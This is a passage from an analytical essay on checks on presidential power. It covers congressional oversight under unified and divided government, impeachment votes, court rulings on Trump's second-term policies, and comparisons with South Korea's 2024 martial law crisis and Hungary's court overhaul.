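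Members of a president's own party therefore seem able to do the most damage with this check but to have the least reason to use it. In 2005 the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman complained that one Republican-controlled committee had heard five hours of testimony on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The House had heard 140 hours on whether Clinton had misused the White House Christmas card list.

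Polarization has also weakened the first two ways of changing policy. In the 1980s, hearings about favours to industry at the Environmental Protection Agency turned the public against Reagan's policy, and he made concessions. The Monkey Cage notes that investigations leading to new laws usually had support from both parties, and that presidents were more likely to give ground when some of their own party wanted change. Without that support, an opposition depends on press coverage, which is hard to predict. House Republicans got little attention outside conservative media for their inquiries into Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt after receiving a federal loan guarantee. Their investigation of the 2012 attack on the US mission in Benghazi, Libya, found little evidence of wrongdoing, but it uncovered Hillary Clinton's private email server and may have cost her the presidency.

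### Whether opposition inquiries are good ones

Kevin McCarthy, then a senior House Republican, publicly counted the damage to Clinton's prospects as a success for the Benghazi committee. If opposition parties investigate to cause such damage, their investigations might be frequent but poor. Light (2013) tested this in *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, using the 100 investigations of government failures between 1945 and 2012 that he judged most significant, including some by presidential commissions. He scored each on 11 qualities, such as thoroughness, seriousness and bipartisanship, and called those with at least eight "heavyweights". He also searched the historical record for signs that each investigation had affected laws or policy.

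| | Divided government (about 63 cases) | Unified government (about 37 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavyweight | 32% | 32% |
| Findings that lasted | 41% | 30% |
| A great deal of impact | 18% | 14% |
| A fair amount of impact | 29% | 22% |

Investigations under divided government were somewhat less thorough and less bipartisan than those under unified government, but broader and more visible. Overall they were about as good and had slightly more impact. The differences are small, and only 16 of the 100 investigations had a great deal of impact. The comparison also can't include investigations that a Congress friendly to the president never opened, so it probably makes unified government look better than it is.

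Light's best and worst examples both come from periods of divided government. He admires the Church Committee, which held at least 126 public hearings and focused on establishing facts. His example of a bad investigation is the 1947 House inquiry into communists in Hollywood, which ended dozens of careers and achieved little else. He found that investigations of personal misconduct rarely led to reform, whichever party ran them. Independent commissions were twice as likely as other investigations to be heavyweights.

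*Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight* (Eldes, Fong and Lowande, 2023) examines individual exchanges between legislators and witnesses rather than whole investigations. Current and former congressional staff compared pairs of exchanges from hearings held between 2007 and 2010, judging which one presented or sought more facts and which one was more clearly meant to embarrass or fluster the witness.

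Hostile questioning was slightly more informative than friendly questioning, and more members attended confrontational hearings. When Obama replaced George W. Bush, Democrats became gentler with witnesses and Republicans became harsher, but neither party's questions became noticeably more or less informative. But readers without experience of Congress who judged the same exchanges thought that hostility crowded out information, so voters may dismiss a useful hearing as a show.

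These results cover the questions members asked, not whether witnesses answered truthfully. They also describe the average exchange, so they don't reflect how many hearings Congress holds. If it holds fewer when one party controls the government, the public learns less in total, even if each question is as good as before.

Partisanship can even correct a bias in the overseer, as Fox and Van Weelden (2010) show in *Partisanship and the effectiveness of oversight*. In their model, an executive proposes a policy and an overseer decides whether to veto it. Each has private information about whether the policy is right and wants to look competent. This can make oversight useless, Fox and Van Weelden (2008) explain in an earlier draft, because if people think the executive is competent, an overseer who disagrees looks like the one who is wrong, so she doesn't veto.

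Suppose the executive's information is right 80% of the time and the overseer's 70%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 38% of cases: 24% in which the executive is right (0.8 × 0.3) and 14% in which the overseer is (0.2 × 0.7). So when they disagree, the overseer has only a 37% chance of being right (14/38). If a bad policy does three times as much harm as blocking a good one, she should still veto the policy, because 0.37 × 3 is more than 0.63. But a veto would reveal her doubts, which are probably mistaken, so an overseer who cares mainly about her reputation will approve the policy.

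An overseer who also gains from making the executive look bad has a reason to speak up, which can offset her bias towards silence. This works only if the partisan gain is moderate, because an overseer who gains too much will veto proposals she knows are sound.

Bussing and Pomirchy's *Congressional oversight and electoral accountability* (2022) describes a drawback that this argument omits. In their model, partisan legislators always investigate, while sincere ones hold back because voters might mistake them for partisans. Partisanship may thus encourage some members to investigate while discouraging those whose judgement the public would have most reason to trust.

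### Three impeachment trials

Impeachment trials are a harder test because senators have to vote on the president himself, and conviction takes two-thirds of those present. The Senate has held three presidential trials in recent decades, one of Clinton and two of Trump.

| Trial and charge | Guilty–not guilty | Co-partisans who voted guilty | Co-partisans needed to convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1999: perjury | 45–55 | 0 of 45 | 12 |
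| Clinton, 1999: obstruction of justice | 50–50 | 0 of 45 | 12 |
| Trump, 2020: abuse of power | 48–52 | 1 of 53 | 20 |
| Trump, 2020: obstruction of Congress | 47–53 | 0 of 53 | 20 |
| Trump, 2021: incitement of insurrection | 57–43 | 7 of 50 | 17 |

The last column shows how many votes from the president's party were needed to convict, even if every senator on the other side voted to convict. The opposition split in 1999, when ten Republicans voted to acquit Clinton of perjury and five voted to acquit him of obstruction. In Trump's two trials, every opposition senator voted to convict on every charge.

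Senators who vote to acquit a president of their own party may have reasons other than blind loyalty. Clinton had lied about an affair, and many Americans who disapproved of that did not think it justified removing him. He was also popular, so Democrats had little to gain from voting against him. In 2020 Mitt Romney of Utah became the first senator to vote to convict a president of his own party.

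Seven Republican senators voted to convict Trump in his second trial, the most from a president's own party in any presidential impeachment trial. He had already left office, which made it easier to convict him but also gave Republicans a reason to acquit, since many of them argued that the Senate could not try a former president. Two of the seven were retiring, and only one, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, had to face voters at the next election. Alaska had recently replaced its party primaries with a single primary open to all voters, so she did not have to win a Republican primary. Seven votes are too few to prove anything, but they are consistent with the view that electoral risk deters legislators from voting against a president of their own party.

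### Congress under Trump in 2025 and 2026

Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers from January 2025. Several of them did vote against Trump, but seldom enough to stop him.

The Senate resisted Trump's tariffs first. In April 2025 it voted 51–48 to end the emergency he had declared to tax imports from Canada, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. In October it passed three more resolutions in three days, one each against his tariffs on Brazil, on Canada and on most other countries. Five Republicans supported the first and four supported each of the others. Two of the five, Mitch McConnell and Thom Tillis, were not running for re-election.

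The House had meanwhile suspended the deadline that would have forced it to vote. In February 2026 three Republicans helped defeat an attempt to extend the suspension. The next day the House voted 219–211 to end the Canadian emergency, with six Republicans in favour. Overriding a veto would have taken 287 votes on the same turnout. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs later that month.

Votes on war showed how quickly members of the president's party can abandon a challenge to him. In June 2025, after Trump bombed nuclear sites in Iran, only one Republican senator, Rand Paul of Kentucky, supported a resolution requiring Congress to approve further attacks, and it failed 47–53. In January 2026, after American forces seized Venezuela's president, five Republicans joined the Democrats to advance a similar resolution by 52–47. Trump said the five should never be elected again. Within a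 week, two of them changed sides after the administration gave them assurances about ground troops, and Vice President JD Vance broke a tie to block the resolution.

Trump later went to war with Iran, also without authorisation. According to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list*, some war powers measures passed, a few with limited bipartisan support, but they were largely symbolic and lacked the force of law.

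Congress did little to protect its control over spending. In June 2025 Trump asked it to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting, following the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which requires a president to seek Congress's approval for such cuts. In July the Senate agreed by 51–48 and the House by 216–213, with two Republicans opposed in each chamber. In late August he asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion. The Act lets a president hold back money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, but this money was due to expire at the end of September, before the 45 days ended, so Trump was able to cancel it without a vote. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, said this broke the law, but her party's leaders took no action to stop it.

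The files on Jeffrey Epstein were the main exception. In July 2025 three Republicans on a House subcommittee voted with the Democrats to subpoena them from the Justice Department, months before the petition that forced a vote on the House floor. After the House passed its bill, the Senate approved it without a roll call. Many of Trump's own supporters had been demanding the files for years, so for once a Republican could defy him and please Republican primary voters. Defying him over withheld foreign aid is unlikely to win the same support. Even with the Epstein files, Democrats say the department improperly redacted or withheld many of the records.

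### What Democrats plan for 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Staff on their committees told NPR that they plan to investigate subjects including the Epstein files, the business interests of Trump and his family, violence by immigration officers, public health policy, the cost of the Iran war, and federal funding for Elon Musk's companies. Democrats also plan to examine Trump's refusal to spend money that Congress had approved. Robert Garcia, who expects to chair the House Oversight Committee, told the administration to get lawyers.

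Democrats have already worked on much of this list from the minority, where they could publish reports and hold unofficial hearings but not issue subpoenas on their own. The new majorities will have that power and, judging by the past century of hearings, will probably use it. Getting answers may be harder, as it was in 2019, when Trump told officials not to testify.

The effects on policy are less certain. Trump can veto any bill that results, and he can't run again, so a fall in his approval would hurt him less directly than it would hurt a president seeking re-election. Such a fall could still matter to Republicans who will face voters in 2028. The House may also vote on impeaching the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, before the new members arrive.

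## When courts rule against the president

Federal courts have stopped far more of President Trump's second-term policies than Congress has. *Here's Who Appointed the Judges Striking Down Trump Policies* (Lucas, 2025) cites Associated Press figures showing that, by early June 2025, courts had blocked 88 of his initiatives at least in part and allowed 49 to stand. The collective action problem that weakens Congress barely affects judges, because a district judge, who hears cases at the lowest level of the federal court system, can halt a policy without asking a party leader or recruiting a majority.

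Judges also have less freedom than members of Congress to avoid a dispute. A committee chair can decline to open an inquiry, but a district judge must decide a valid case. Only the Supreme Court chooses most of its cases.

### Judgment without force

Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist 78* (1788) that judges should keep their posts for as long as they behave well. He thought the judiciary was the weakest branch because it commands no soldiers and controls no money. It has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and it needs the executive's help even to carry out its rulings. He thought permanent tenure was its best protection, since judges on temporary commissions would try to please whoever could renew them. Hamilton added that the courts would endanger liberty only if they joined forces with another branch.

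Tenure and a secure salary make judges more independent than most other officials, but they don't give judges a motive to rule against a president, and judges win no votes by doing so. A column in SCOTUSblog (2026) suggests that judges care about their reputation for integrity. Many also have firm views about the law, which is one reason presidents choose them so carefully.

Presidents now face fewer limits from the Senate when they choose judges. The Senate ended the minority's power to block most nominees, and a few years later, in 2017, it stopped letting senators veto appeals court nominees from their own states. Confirmation has also become more partisan. Brookings' *Paucity of vacancies slows Trump’s effort to reshape courts* (2026) shows that 18 of the 21 district judges confirmed in 2025 received 40 or more votes against, while none of the first ten confirmed in Trump's first term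 did.

No president appoints every federal judge. As of January 2026, Democratic presidents had appointed almost 60% of full-time district judges and about half of full-time appeals court judges, while Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine Supreme Court justices. Judges can also choose when to retire. Between the 2016 election and January 2018, 19 appeals court judges left full-time service or announced that they would. In the same period after the 2024 election, three did. Brookings speculates that Trump's attacks on judges have made some of them reluctant to let him pick their successors.

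### How judges voted in 2025 and 2026

Thirteen courts of appeals sit above the 94 district courts, and their judges usually hear cases in panels of three. *Trump's 'Superstar' Appellate Judges Have Voted 133 to 12 in His Favor* (Schwartz and Schartz, 2026), a *New York Times* analysis, covers 156 appellate rulings on Trump's agenda from 20 January to 31 December 2025. The appellate judges he appointed voted 133 times to let his policies take effect and 12 times against them.

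Court Accountability, a watchdog group, counted 245 district court orders, according to The Daily Beast's *New Study Shows Shocking Extent of Trump Appointees’ Loyalty*. AlterNet's *Alarm over Supreme Court's 'undeniable' support of Trump over and over again* notes that two former counsels to Democratic senators lead the group. *Are Trump Judges Different?* (2025), by Daniel Klerman, a law professor at the University of Southern California, covers votes at all three court levels up to 24 August 2025, but only in challenges to Trump's immigration policies.

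The table shows how often each group of judges sided with the administration.

| Sample | Trump appointees | Other Republican appointees | Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| District court orders, to January 2026 (Court Accountability) | 69% | 21% | 39% |
| Appeals court votes, 2025 (*New York Times*) | 92% | Lower, figure not stated | 27% |
| District and appeals court votes on immigration, to August 2025 (Klerman) | 58% | 29% | 21% |
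| Supreme Court votes on immigration, to August 2025 (Klerman) | 67% | 78% | 17% |

The administration won more often at each higher level of the courts. It won 41% of the district court orders in Court Accountability's sample and about half of the appellate rulings in the *Times* count. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* found that the administration won 21 of 27 emergency orders at the Supreme Court between January 2025 and January 2026. By the end of March 2026, it had won there 25 of 29 times, according to Colorado Politics' *Appellate court slap downs in Trump cases highlight mounting tension* (2026).

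Trump's lower-court appointees stand out in all of these counts, but some of the figures rest on few decisions. Court Accountability's percentages imply that each group of Republican appointees issued only a few dozen of the 245 orders. Klerman counted 19 lower-court votes by Trump appointees and 21 by other Republican appointees, and the difference in how the two groups voted falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

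Klerman also found that Trump's lower-court appointees aged 55 or under voted for the government 80% of the time, compared with 33% for older ones. He thinks the most plausible explanation is that younger judges hope for promotion. Over the past decade, three-quarters of the district judges who were promoted to an appeals court were 55 or younger. Hamilton wanted to stop judges from courting whoever could renew their commissions, and a president who can promote them creates the same temptation. But the comparison involves ten votes by younger judges and nine by older ones. It also lacks a control group, because all the judges in the sample appointed by earlier Republican presidents were over 55. The younger Trump appointees may simply hold different views from the older ones.

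### Why the counts disagree

Plaintiffs can often choose where to sue, so they pick courts where they expect a friendly judge. Many challengers to Trump's policies now file in the area covered by the appeals court for most of New England, where Democratic appointees have long dominated. That court ruled against his policies 74% of the time in the *Times* count. Conservatives complain about this practice, although Lucas quotes a Heritage Foundation lawyer who says conservative groups do the same when a Democrat is president. A high loss rate in the district courts therefore reflects the plaintiffs' choice of court as well as the legal strength of the policies.

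The government also chooses which losses to appeal. Suppose district courts block 75 of 100 policies. The government appeals the 30 cases in which its arguments are strongest and wins 20. It takes five of its ten losses to the Supreme Court and wins four. Its success rate rises from 25% to 67% to 80%, even if judges at every level are equally sympathetic. Despite the 80% success rate at the Supreme Court, 51 of the 100 policies remain blocked. Democracy Forward (2026), an organisation that sues the administration, notes that fewer than 5% of more than 600 cases had reached the Supreme Court.

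The law professor Steve Vladeck says in *Trump-appointed judges are letting his immigration enforcement blitz continue* (Cole, 2026) that district judges tend to see themselves as problem-solvers, while appellate judges are further from the urgency of a case and treat it more abstractly. Sometimes a reversal corrects a judge who has gone too far. In March 2026 an appeals court threw out an order by Sara Ellis, an Obama appointee, that limited the use of force by immigration agents in the Chicago area. The majority wrote that she had in effect made her court the supervisor of all executive activity in the city, which itself violated the separation of powers.

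The *Times* count mixes emergency orders with final rulings. An appeals court can issue an administrative stay, which briefly suspends a lower court's order while the judges decide whether to grant a longer stay that lasts for the whole appeal. The Contrarian's *Donald Trump Is Losing in Court*, by two lawyers who oppose the administration, objects that the *Times* gave both kinds of stay equal weight. A court that grants the brief stay and then refuses the longer one has, on the whole, ruled against Trump.

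This objection is weaker than it first appears, because Schwartz and Schartz also give separate figures for each type of ruling. Trump's appointees sided with him in 97% of votes on administrative stays, 88% on longer stays and 100% on final rulings. The Contrarian also points out that more than half of the favourable votes came from three judges in Washington, DC, whom the court's rotation repeatedly put on emergency panels. Those three voted for the administration 75 times and against it three times. Without them, the count is 58 to 9, or 87%, so the rotation greatly increased the number of favourable votes but hardly changed the rate.

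The choice of cases makes a bigger difference. The *Times* left out most immigration cases that concerned only one person. The Contrarian calculates that the administration lost about 66% of all rulings in the *Times* data, and that adding 309 losses and 14 wins in individual immigration cases raises this to 76%. Democracy Forward counts 33 Trump appointees among the 308 judges who ruled against the administration in suits over immigration detention.

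Random assignment makes comparisons between judges fairer because neither side can choose them. Appeals courts assign judges to panels roughly at random, and *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, 2026) uses this to compare panels in the same court and year, covering 32,771 panels between 2017 and 2025. Each additional Republican appointee raised the chance of a conservative outcome by about seven percentage points. Replacing another Republican president's appointee with one of Trump's changed that chance by at most about 1.5 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

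Individual votes differed more than outcomes did. Trump appointees who sat with two Democratic appointees were three to four points more likely to vote conservatively than other Republican appointees in the same position, and they wrote dissents more often. A dissent doesn't change who wins, so a study of outcomes alone would miss these differences.

These results are consistent with the 133–12 count. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler measured whether decisions were conservative, not whether they helped the president. For example, they counted a vote for a criminal defendant as liberal, whoever was in office. Joe Biden was president for about four of the nine years they studied, and a conservative judge might well rule against him. They also used published opinions, while courts decided many of the disputes over Trump's agenda through emergency orders. Trump's appointees may therefore be fairly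 ordinary Republican judges in most cases but unusually favourable to him when his own programme is at stake.

No success rate proves bias by itself, because some policies have a weaker legal basis than others. A former Arizona solicitor general told the *Times* that 50–50 is not a neutral baseline, and noted that about a quarter of the votes by Biden's appointees had gone Trump's way. Judges also still sometimes rule against the presidents who appointed them. In October 2026 the administration tried to stop California from counting the postal ballots of 20,000 registered voters who it claimed were not citizens. It lost 2–1 on appeal, with a Trump appointee ruling against it (Adams, 2026, *Trump Judge Humiliates Him Week Before Midterms*).

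### How earlier presidents fared

The best comparison with earlier presidents comes from Trump's first term. ABA Journal's *Trump administration wins only 36% of time before GOP-appointed judges* describes a study by Bethany Davis Noll of New York University, who tracked challenges to agency rules and other policies. Trump's administration won 17% of these cases, compared with about 70% for earlier administrations. It won 36% of the time before Republican appointees, while four earlier presidents of both parties had won 68% to 84% of the time before judges appointed by presidents of their own party.

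In half of the cases that the first Trump administration lost, the agency had failed to follow the required public comment procedure, give a reasoned explanation, or both. Even friendly judges would not excuse these failures. Courts were often checking how the executive had made a decision, and an agency could sometimes prepare better and try again.

No equally long data series covers Trump's second term. Raw totals would mislead because opponents had much more to challenge. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025 alone, while Biden signed 162 in four years. District judges issued more nationwide injunctions, orders that block a policy for everyone, in 2025 than under any earlier president except Trump in his first term. The Supreme Court has since restricted their use.

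### The tariff ruling

*Learning Resources v. Trump* concerned a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" imports during a national emergency. Trump had declared emergencies over trade deficits and the smuggling of fentanyl, an opioid, and used the law to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. A toy company and other importers sued. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorise tariffs.

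Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the law mentions neither tariffs nor duties. He argued that Congress grants taxing authority "separately and expressly" and doesn't leave it to be inferred from permission to regulate (quoted in Reason, 2026). Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* notes that only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, both Trump appointees, joined him in a narrower part of the ruling.

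Brett Kavanaugh, one of Trump's three appointees, dissented with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. In the passage Education Week (2026) quotes, he argued that tariffs, like quotas and embargoes, are a traditional way to regulate imports. He also warned that the government might have to refund billions of dollars to importers who had already passed the cost on to their customers.

After the ruling, a president who wants tariffs of this kind once again has to persuade Congress to pass a bill. If Congress does nothing, the president can't impose them, so opponents no longer need the votes to override a veto. The Court restored this check without help from the legislators who had lost it, because the importers had a strong financial reason to sue.

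But the check came late and was only partial. Trump had announced his broadest tariffs ten months before the ruling, and the government had since collected an estimated $200 billion or more. *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (Howe, 2026) reports that the Court did not decide whether or how importers should get the money back. The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling* lists several other laws under which a president can still impose tariffs.

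The Court's 2023 decision on Biden's student debt plan was also 6–3 and also depended on whether an existing law gave the president enough authority. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh ruled against Biden but for Trump, and the three Democratic appointees did the opposite. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett ruled against both presidents. The two laws used different words, so a justice could in good faith have reached different conclusions about them. Still, if either of the other two groups had held a majority, the Court would have stopped only one of the two policies.

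### The power to dismiss commissioners

Four months later the same Court enlarged the president's power. The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer protection law, and Congress had allowed presidents to remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump removed one commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, because his administration considered such limits unconstitutional. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the six Republican appointees agreed with him and the three Democratic appointees dissented. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning on both sides.

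Roberts, again writing for the majority, started from the Constitution's statement that "the executive power" belongs to a president. He argued that because one person holds that power, anyone else who exercises it must answer to the president, and that officials the president can't dismiss don't. He found support in the debates of the first Congress, which created the first executive departments in 1789. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases within the agency and sues people in court, and Roberts counted all of these as executive functions. The Court therefore overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit on removing FTC commissioners.

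Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the delegates in Philadelphia never debated it. Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887, and early judges and writers had disagreed about how far the president's power went. She thought the Court should not have declared the question settled given that disagreement. She also asked how the majority could exempt the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from a rule it claimed to find in the Constitution.

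The exemption mattered the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before her appointment. The Court voted 5–4 to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues, with Kavanaugh joining Roberts and the three Democratic appointees. Bomboy (2026) describes the ruling as narrow in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The law lets presidents remove governors only "for cause", and Roberts concluded that the government had probably broken it by giving Cook no chance to respond. Otherwise, he reasoned, a president could in effect fire governors at will. Thomas dissented, arguing that the law requires neither notice nor a hearing. Trump may still be able to remove her after a proper process.

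*Slaughter* weakened a check inside the executive. Most of these commissions give the president's party a bare majority of seats and leave the rest to the other party. Members with secure posts could vote against the president's wishes and publish their objections. Limits on removing commissioners at dozens of other agencies now look unlikely to survive. The threat of dismissal can also silence other officials who monitor the executive from within, such as inspectors general.

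The majority's position has a democratic argument in its favor. Voters can't remove a commissioner, and presidents can disclaim responsibility for an independent agency's unpopular decisions. If presidents control the agencies, voters know whom to blame. But Ferejohn and Hills argue that elections are a crude check. The president also gains control over powers that Congress might never have given an agency without protecting its commissioners from removal. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared this concern and wanted those powers to return to Congress and the courts.

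Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by taking powers back from the commissions, or by requiring support from a commissioner of the minority party before an agency can act. Either change would need a new law, and Gorsuch expected presidents to veto anything that reduced their control. Congress would therefore probably need two-thirds of each chamber, whereas the president needed a majority in each to regain the power he lost in *Learning Resources*.

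### Whether the executive obeys

A ruling restrains a president only if officials carry it out. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) lists cases in which judges expressed concern that the second Trump administration had not complied with their orders. Its editors have since updated the study, and by March 2026 it listed 34 cases. A separate count from June 2026 adds at least 740 more, brought by individual immigration detainees.

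In some of these cases, the government complied late or a judge only suspected evasion, while in others judges found that it had deliberately disobeyed. For example, after the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, a judge described its refusal to hand over information as wilful and in bad faith, though it eventually brought him back.

A dispute over bond hearings shows how officials can limit a ruling's effect without openly rejecting the court's authority. In December 2025 Judge Sunshine Sykes, a Biden appointee, struck down a policy of holding immigrants without the chance of release on bond. According to Fortune (2026), a senior Justice Department official insisted that her ruling wasn't binding, and the administration kept refusing bond hearings around the country. In February Sykes accused officials of trying "to erode any semblance of separation of powers".

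The SCOTUSblog column is more optimistic, contending that judges' orders "are being followed". This may be mostly right for the large lawsuits over policy, since 34 cases is a small share of the many hundreds opponents have filed. The claim is much harder to defend for immigration detention. Every importer would have noticed if officials had kept collecting the tariffs, but when officials ignore an order to release one detainee, perhaps only the family and a lawyer will know.

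Judges can hold officials in contempt and fine or jail them, but the marshals who enforce such orders work for the Justice Department. Judges can also stop presuming that officials have acted properly and for the reasons they give, a presumption that normally spares the government from having to produce documents and witnesses. Just Security lists 90 cases in which judges distrusted what the administration told them. One magistrate judge wrote, "High deference is out; trust, but verify is in." Judges don't need marshals to withdraw their trust, and losing it hurts the government because it appears in court more than anyone else.

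Higher courts can still shield officials from the consequences of disobeying a lower court. Planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador did not turn back despite a court order. When a district judge tried to find out why, Trump's appointees on the appeals court held up the inquiry for more than six months.

### Courts and divided government

Levinson and Pildes argue that party control changes how Congress treats a president, and it may also change how freely courts can act. A party that holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress can punish judges or rewrite the laws they have interpreted. When the parties share power, each can block the other's attempts to do so.

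A court has more freedom to interpret a law when government is divided than when it is unified. Suppose the possible readings of a law run from 0 to 100. Under divided government, the deciding member of the House wants 30, the deciding senator wants 50 and the president wants 80. Any ruling between 30 and 80 will survive, because changing it would make at least one of the three worse off. Under unified government, the three might want 70, 75 and 80. If the court ruled for 40, they would pass a new law to override it, since all three would prefer 70. The court can therefore safely choose only between 70 and 80.

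This reasoning applies best to rulings about what a statute means, as in *Learning Resources*, because Congress can't reverse a constitutional ruling like *Slaughter* with an ordinary law. The reasoning also assumes that a unified government will act together, but it often doesn't. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, could not get a Democratic Senate to add justices to the Court that had blocked much of his New Deal. In 2025 district judges repeatedly ruled against Trump while his party held both chambers, so unified government doesn't prevent courts from checking a president.

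Unified government could still weaken the courts as a check on the president, but recent counts of rulings against him can't show whether it does, because every ruling counted came under unified government. Simply counting his losses after Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 won't settle the question either, because a president who can't get bills passed has more reason to act alone, which gives opponents more to challenge in court.

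Divided government should have its clearest effect on appointments. *Trump-appointed judges continue to undermine fundamental rights and freedoms* (McNeil, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans are preparing to confirm more of Trump's nominees before they lose their majority. After that, he won't be able to promote a judge without Democratic support. If hope of promotion explains Klerman's results, Trump's younger appointees should then start to vote more like the older ones, unless they wait for the next Republican Senate.

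## Checks in other countries and rules that protect the opposition

When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, an opposition majority in the legislature ended it within hours. In Hungary, one party won two-thirds of parliament's only chamber in 2010 and used that majority to remake the courts. The two cases test Levinson and Pildes's argument under very different constitutions. Some countries have given the opposition a share in the checks to try to make them depend less on who won the last election.

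### Martial law in South Korea

South Koreans elect their president and single-chamber National Assembly separately. Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, won the presidency in 2022, but in April 2024 opposition parties won 192 of the Assembly's 300 seats and his People Power Party won 108. The Assembly cut his budget and impeached several officials, and he vetoed about two dozen bills.

Late on 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law on television. The army banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers and police moved to seal its building. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so the opposition had to get 151 members into the chamber. Members climbed fences while their staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Shortly after 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously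 to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three hours later.

Removing him was harder, because impeaching a president takes 200 votes and the opposition needed eight of them from Yoon's party. On 7 December all but three members of his party refused to vote. Only 195 votes were cast, so the motion could not pass, and the Assembly never counted them. The ballot is secret, which should make it safer to defect, but the boycott took away that protection because any member who went in to vote was openly defying the party.

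Over the next week, officials described orders to seize politicians, including the party's own leader, Han Dong-hoon, and Yoon vowed on television to fight to the end. Gallup Korea put his approval at 11%. The party still opposed impeachment at the end of that week but let its members take part in the vote. This time all 300 legislators voted, 204 for impeachment and 85 against. If the opposition was united, 12 members of Yoon's party voted to impeach him and another 11 abstained or spoiled their ballots. Han, who had supported impeachment, lost the party leadership two days later.

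The vote suspended Yoon from office and sent the case to the Constitutional Court, where removal takes six votes. Three of its nine seats were empty, so a single dissent would have kept him in office. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, became acting president and refused to appoint the three judges the Assembly had chosen. The Assembly impeached Han as well, and his replacement appointed two of the three. On 4 April 2025 all eight judges, one of whom Yoon had nominated, voted to remove him. Seven of the same eight had voted against removing Han 11 days earlier, so the court wasn't simply following the opposition. A criminal court later sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection.

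These votes fit the party explanation well. About 90% of opposition members voted to lift martial law, compared with 17% of Yoon's party. If his party had held 192 seats and the opposition 108, the same rates would have produced 129 votes, 22 too few to lift martial law. The calculation is rough because soldiers and police kept some members out, and because a president with a friendly majority would have had less reason to declare martial law.

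Members of a president's own party can go much further when the president becomes a burden to them. In December 2016 the Assembly impeached Park Geun-hye, another conservative, by 234 votes to 56 over a corruption scandal. Her approval was around 4%, and at least 62 of her party's 128 members must have voted against her. The party then split and lost the presidency, which gave its successors a reason to hesitate over impeaching Yoon.

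### Hungary under a two-thirds majority

Hungary has a parliamentary system, so the governing party normally controls the legislature, where two-thirds of the members can amend the constitution. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won about 53% of the party-list vote and 68% of the seats. They then changed the courts in several steps.

1. *Nominations (2010).* A committee with one member from each party in parliament had proposed judges for the Constitutional Court. Fidesz allocated its places in proportion to seats, which let Fidesz nominate judges alone. It already had the two-thirds majority needed to elect them.

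2. *Jurisdiction (2010).* When the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay, parliament took away its power to review most budget and tax laws.

3. *Size and leadership (2011).* Parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. It also took over the choice of the court's president, whom the judges had previously elected themselves.

4. *Retirement (2011).* Parliament lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior ones. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) recalls that the European Union's highest court found this unlawful in 2012. The next year, the government lifted the age limit so that five Constitutional Court judges it favoured could stay.

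5. *The Supreme Court (2012).* A new constitution renamed the Supreme Court, and parliament used the change to end the term of its chief justice, András Baka, three years early. A new office, led by the wife of a senior Fidesz politician, gained wide powers over the appointment of ordinary judges.

After these changes, Hungary still had a parliament, a president and a Constitutional Court, but Fidesz chose most of the people who could use these institutions to check the government. International courts ruled against the government, but their rulings reversed little. According to AP (2026), the European Court of Human Rights found in 2014 that Baka's dismissal was connected to his criticism of the judicial changes. He did not get his post back.

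The table applies the five conditions from Madison's argument to both countries.

| Condition | South Korea, 2024–25 | Hungary, 2010–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Held. The Assembly could end martial law and impeach, although soldiers nearly kept members out. | Weakened. The Constitutional Court lost much of its power over budgets. |
| Motive | Held for the opposition and a minority of Yoon's co-partisans. | Mostly failed. The majority gained by protecting its leader. |
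| Conflicting interests | Held. The opposition had 192 of 300 seats. | Failed between parliament and government. |
| Independence | Mostly held, but an acting president could delay appointments to the court. | Failed by degrees as Fidesz filled the courts. |
| A public able to judge | Held. People watched events live. | Weakened by media loyal to Fidesz, but voters could still remove it. |

### What the 2026 election changed

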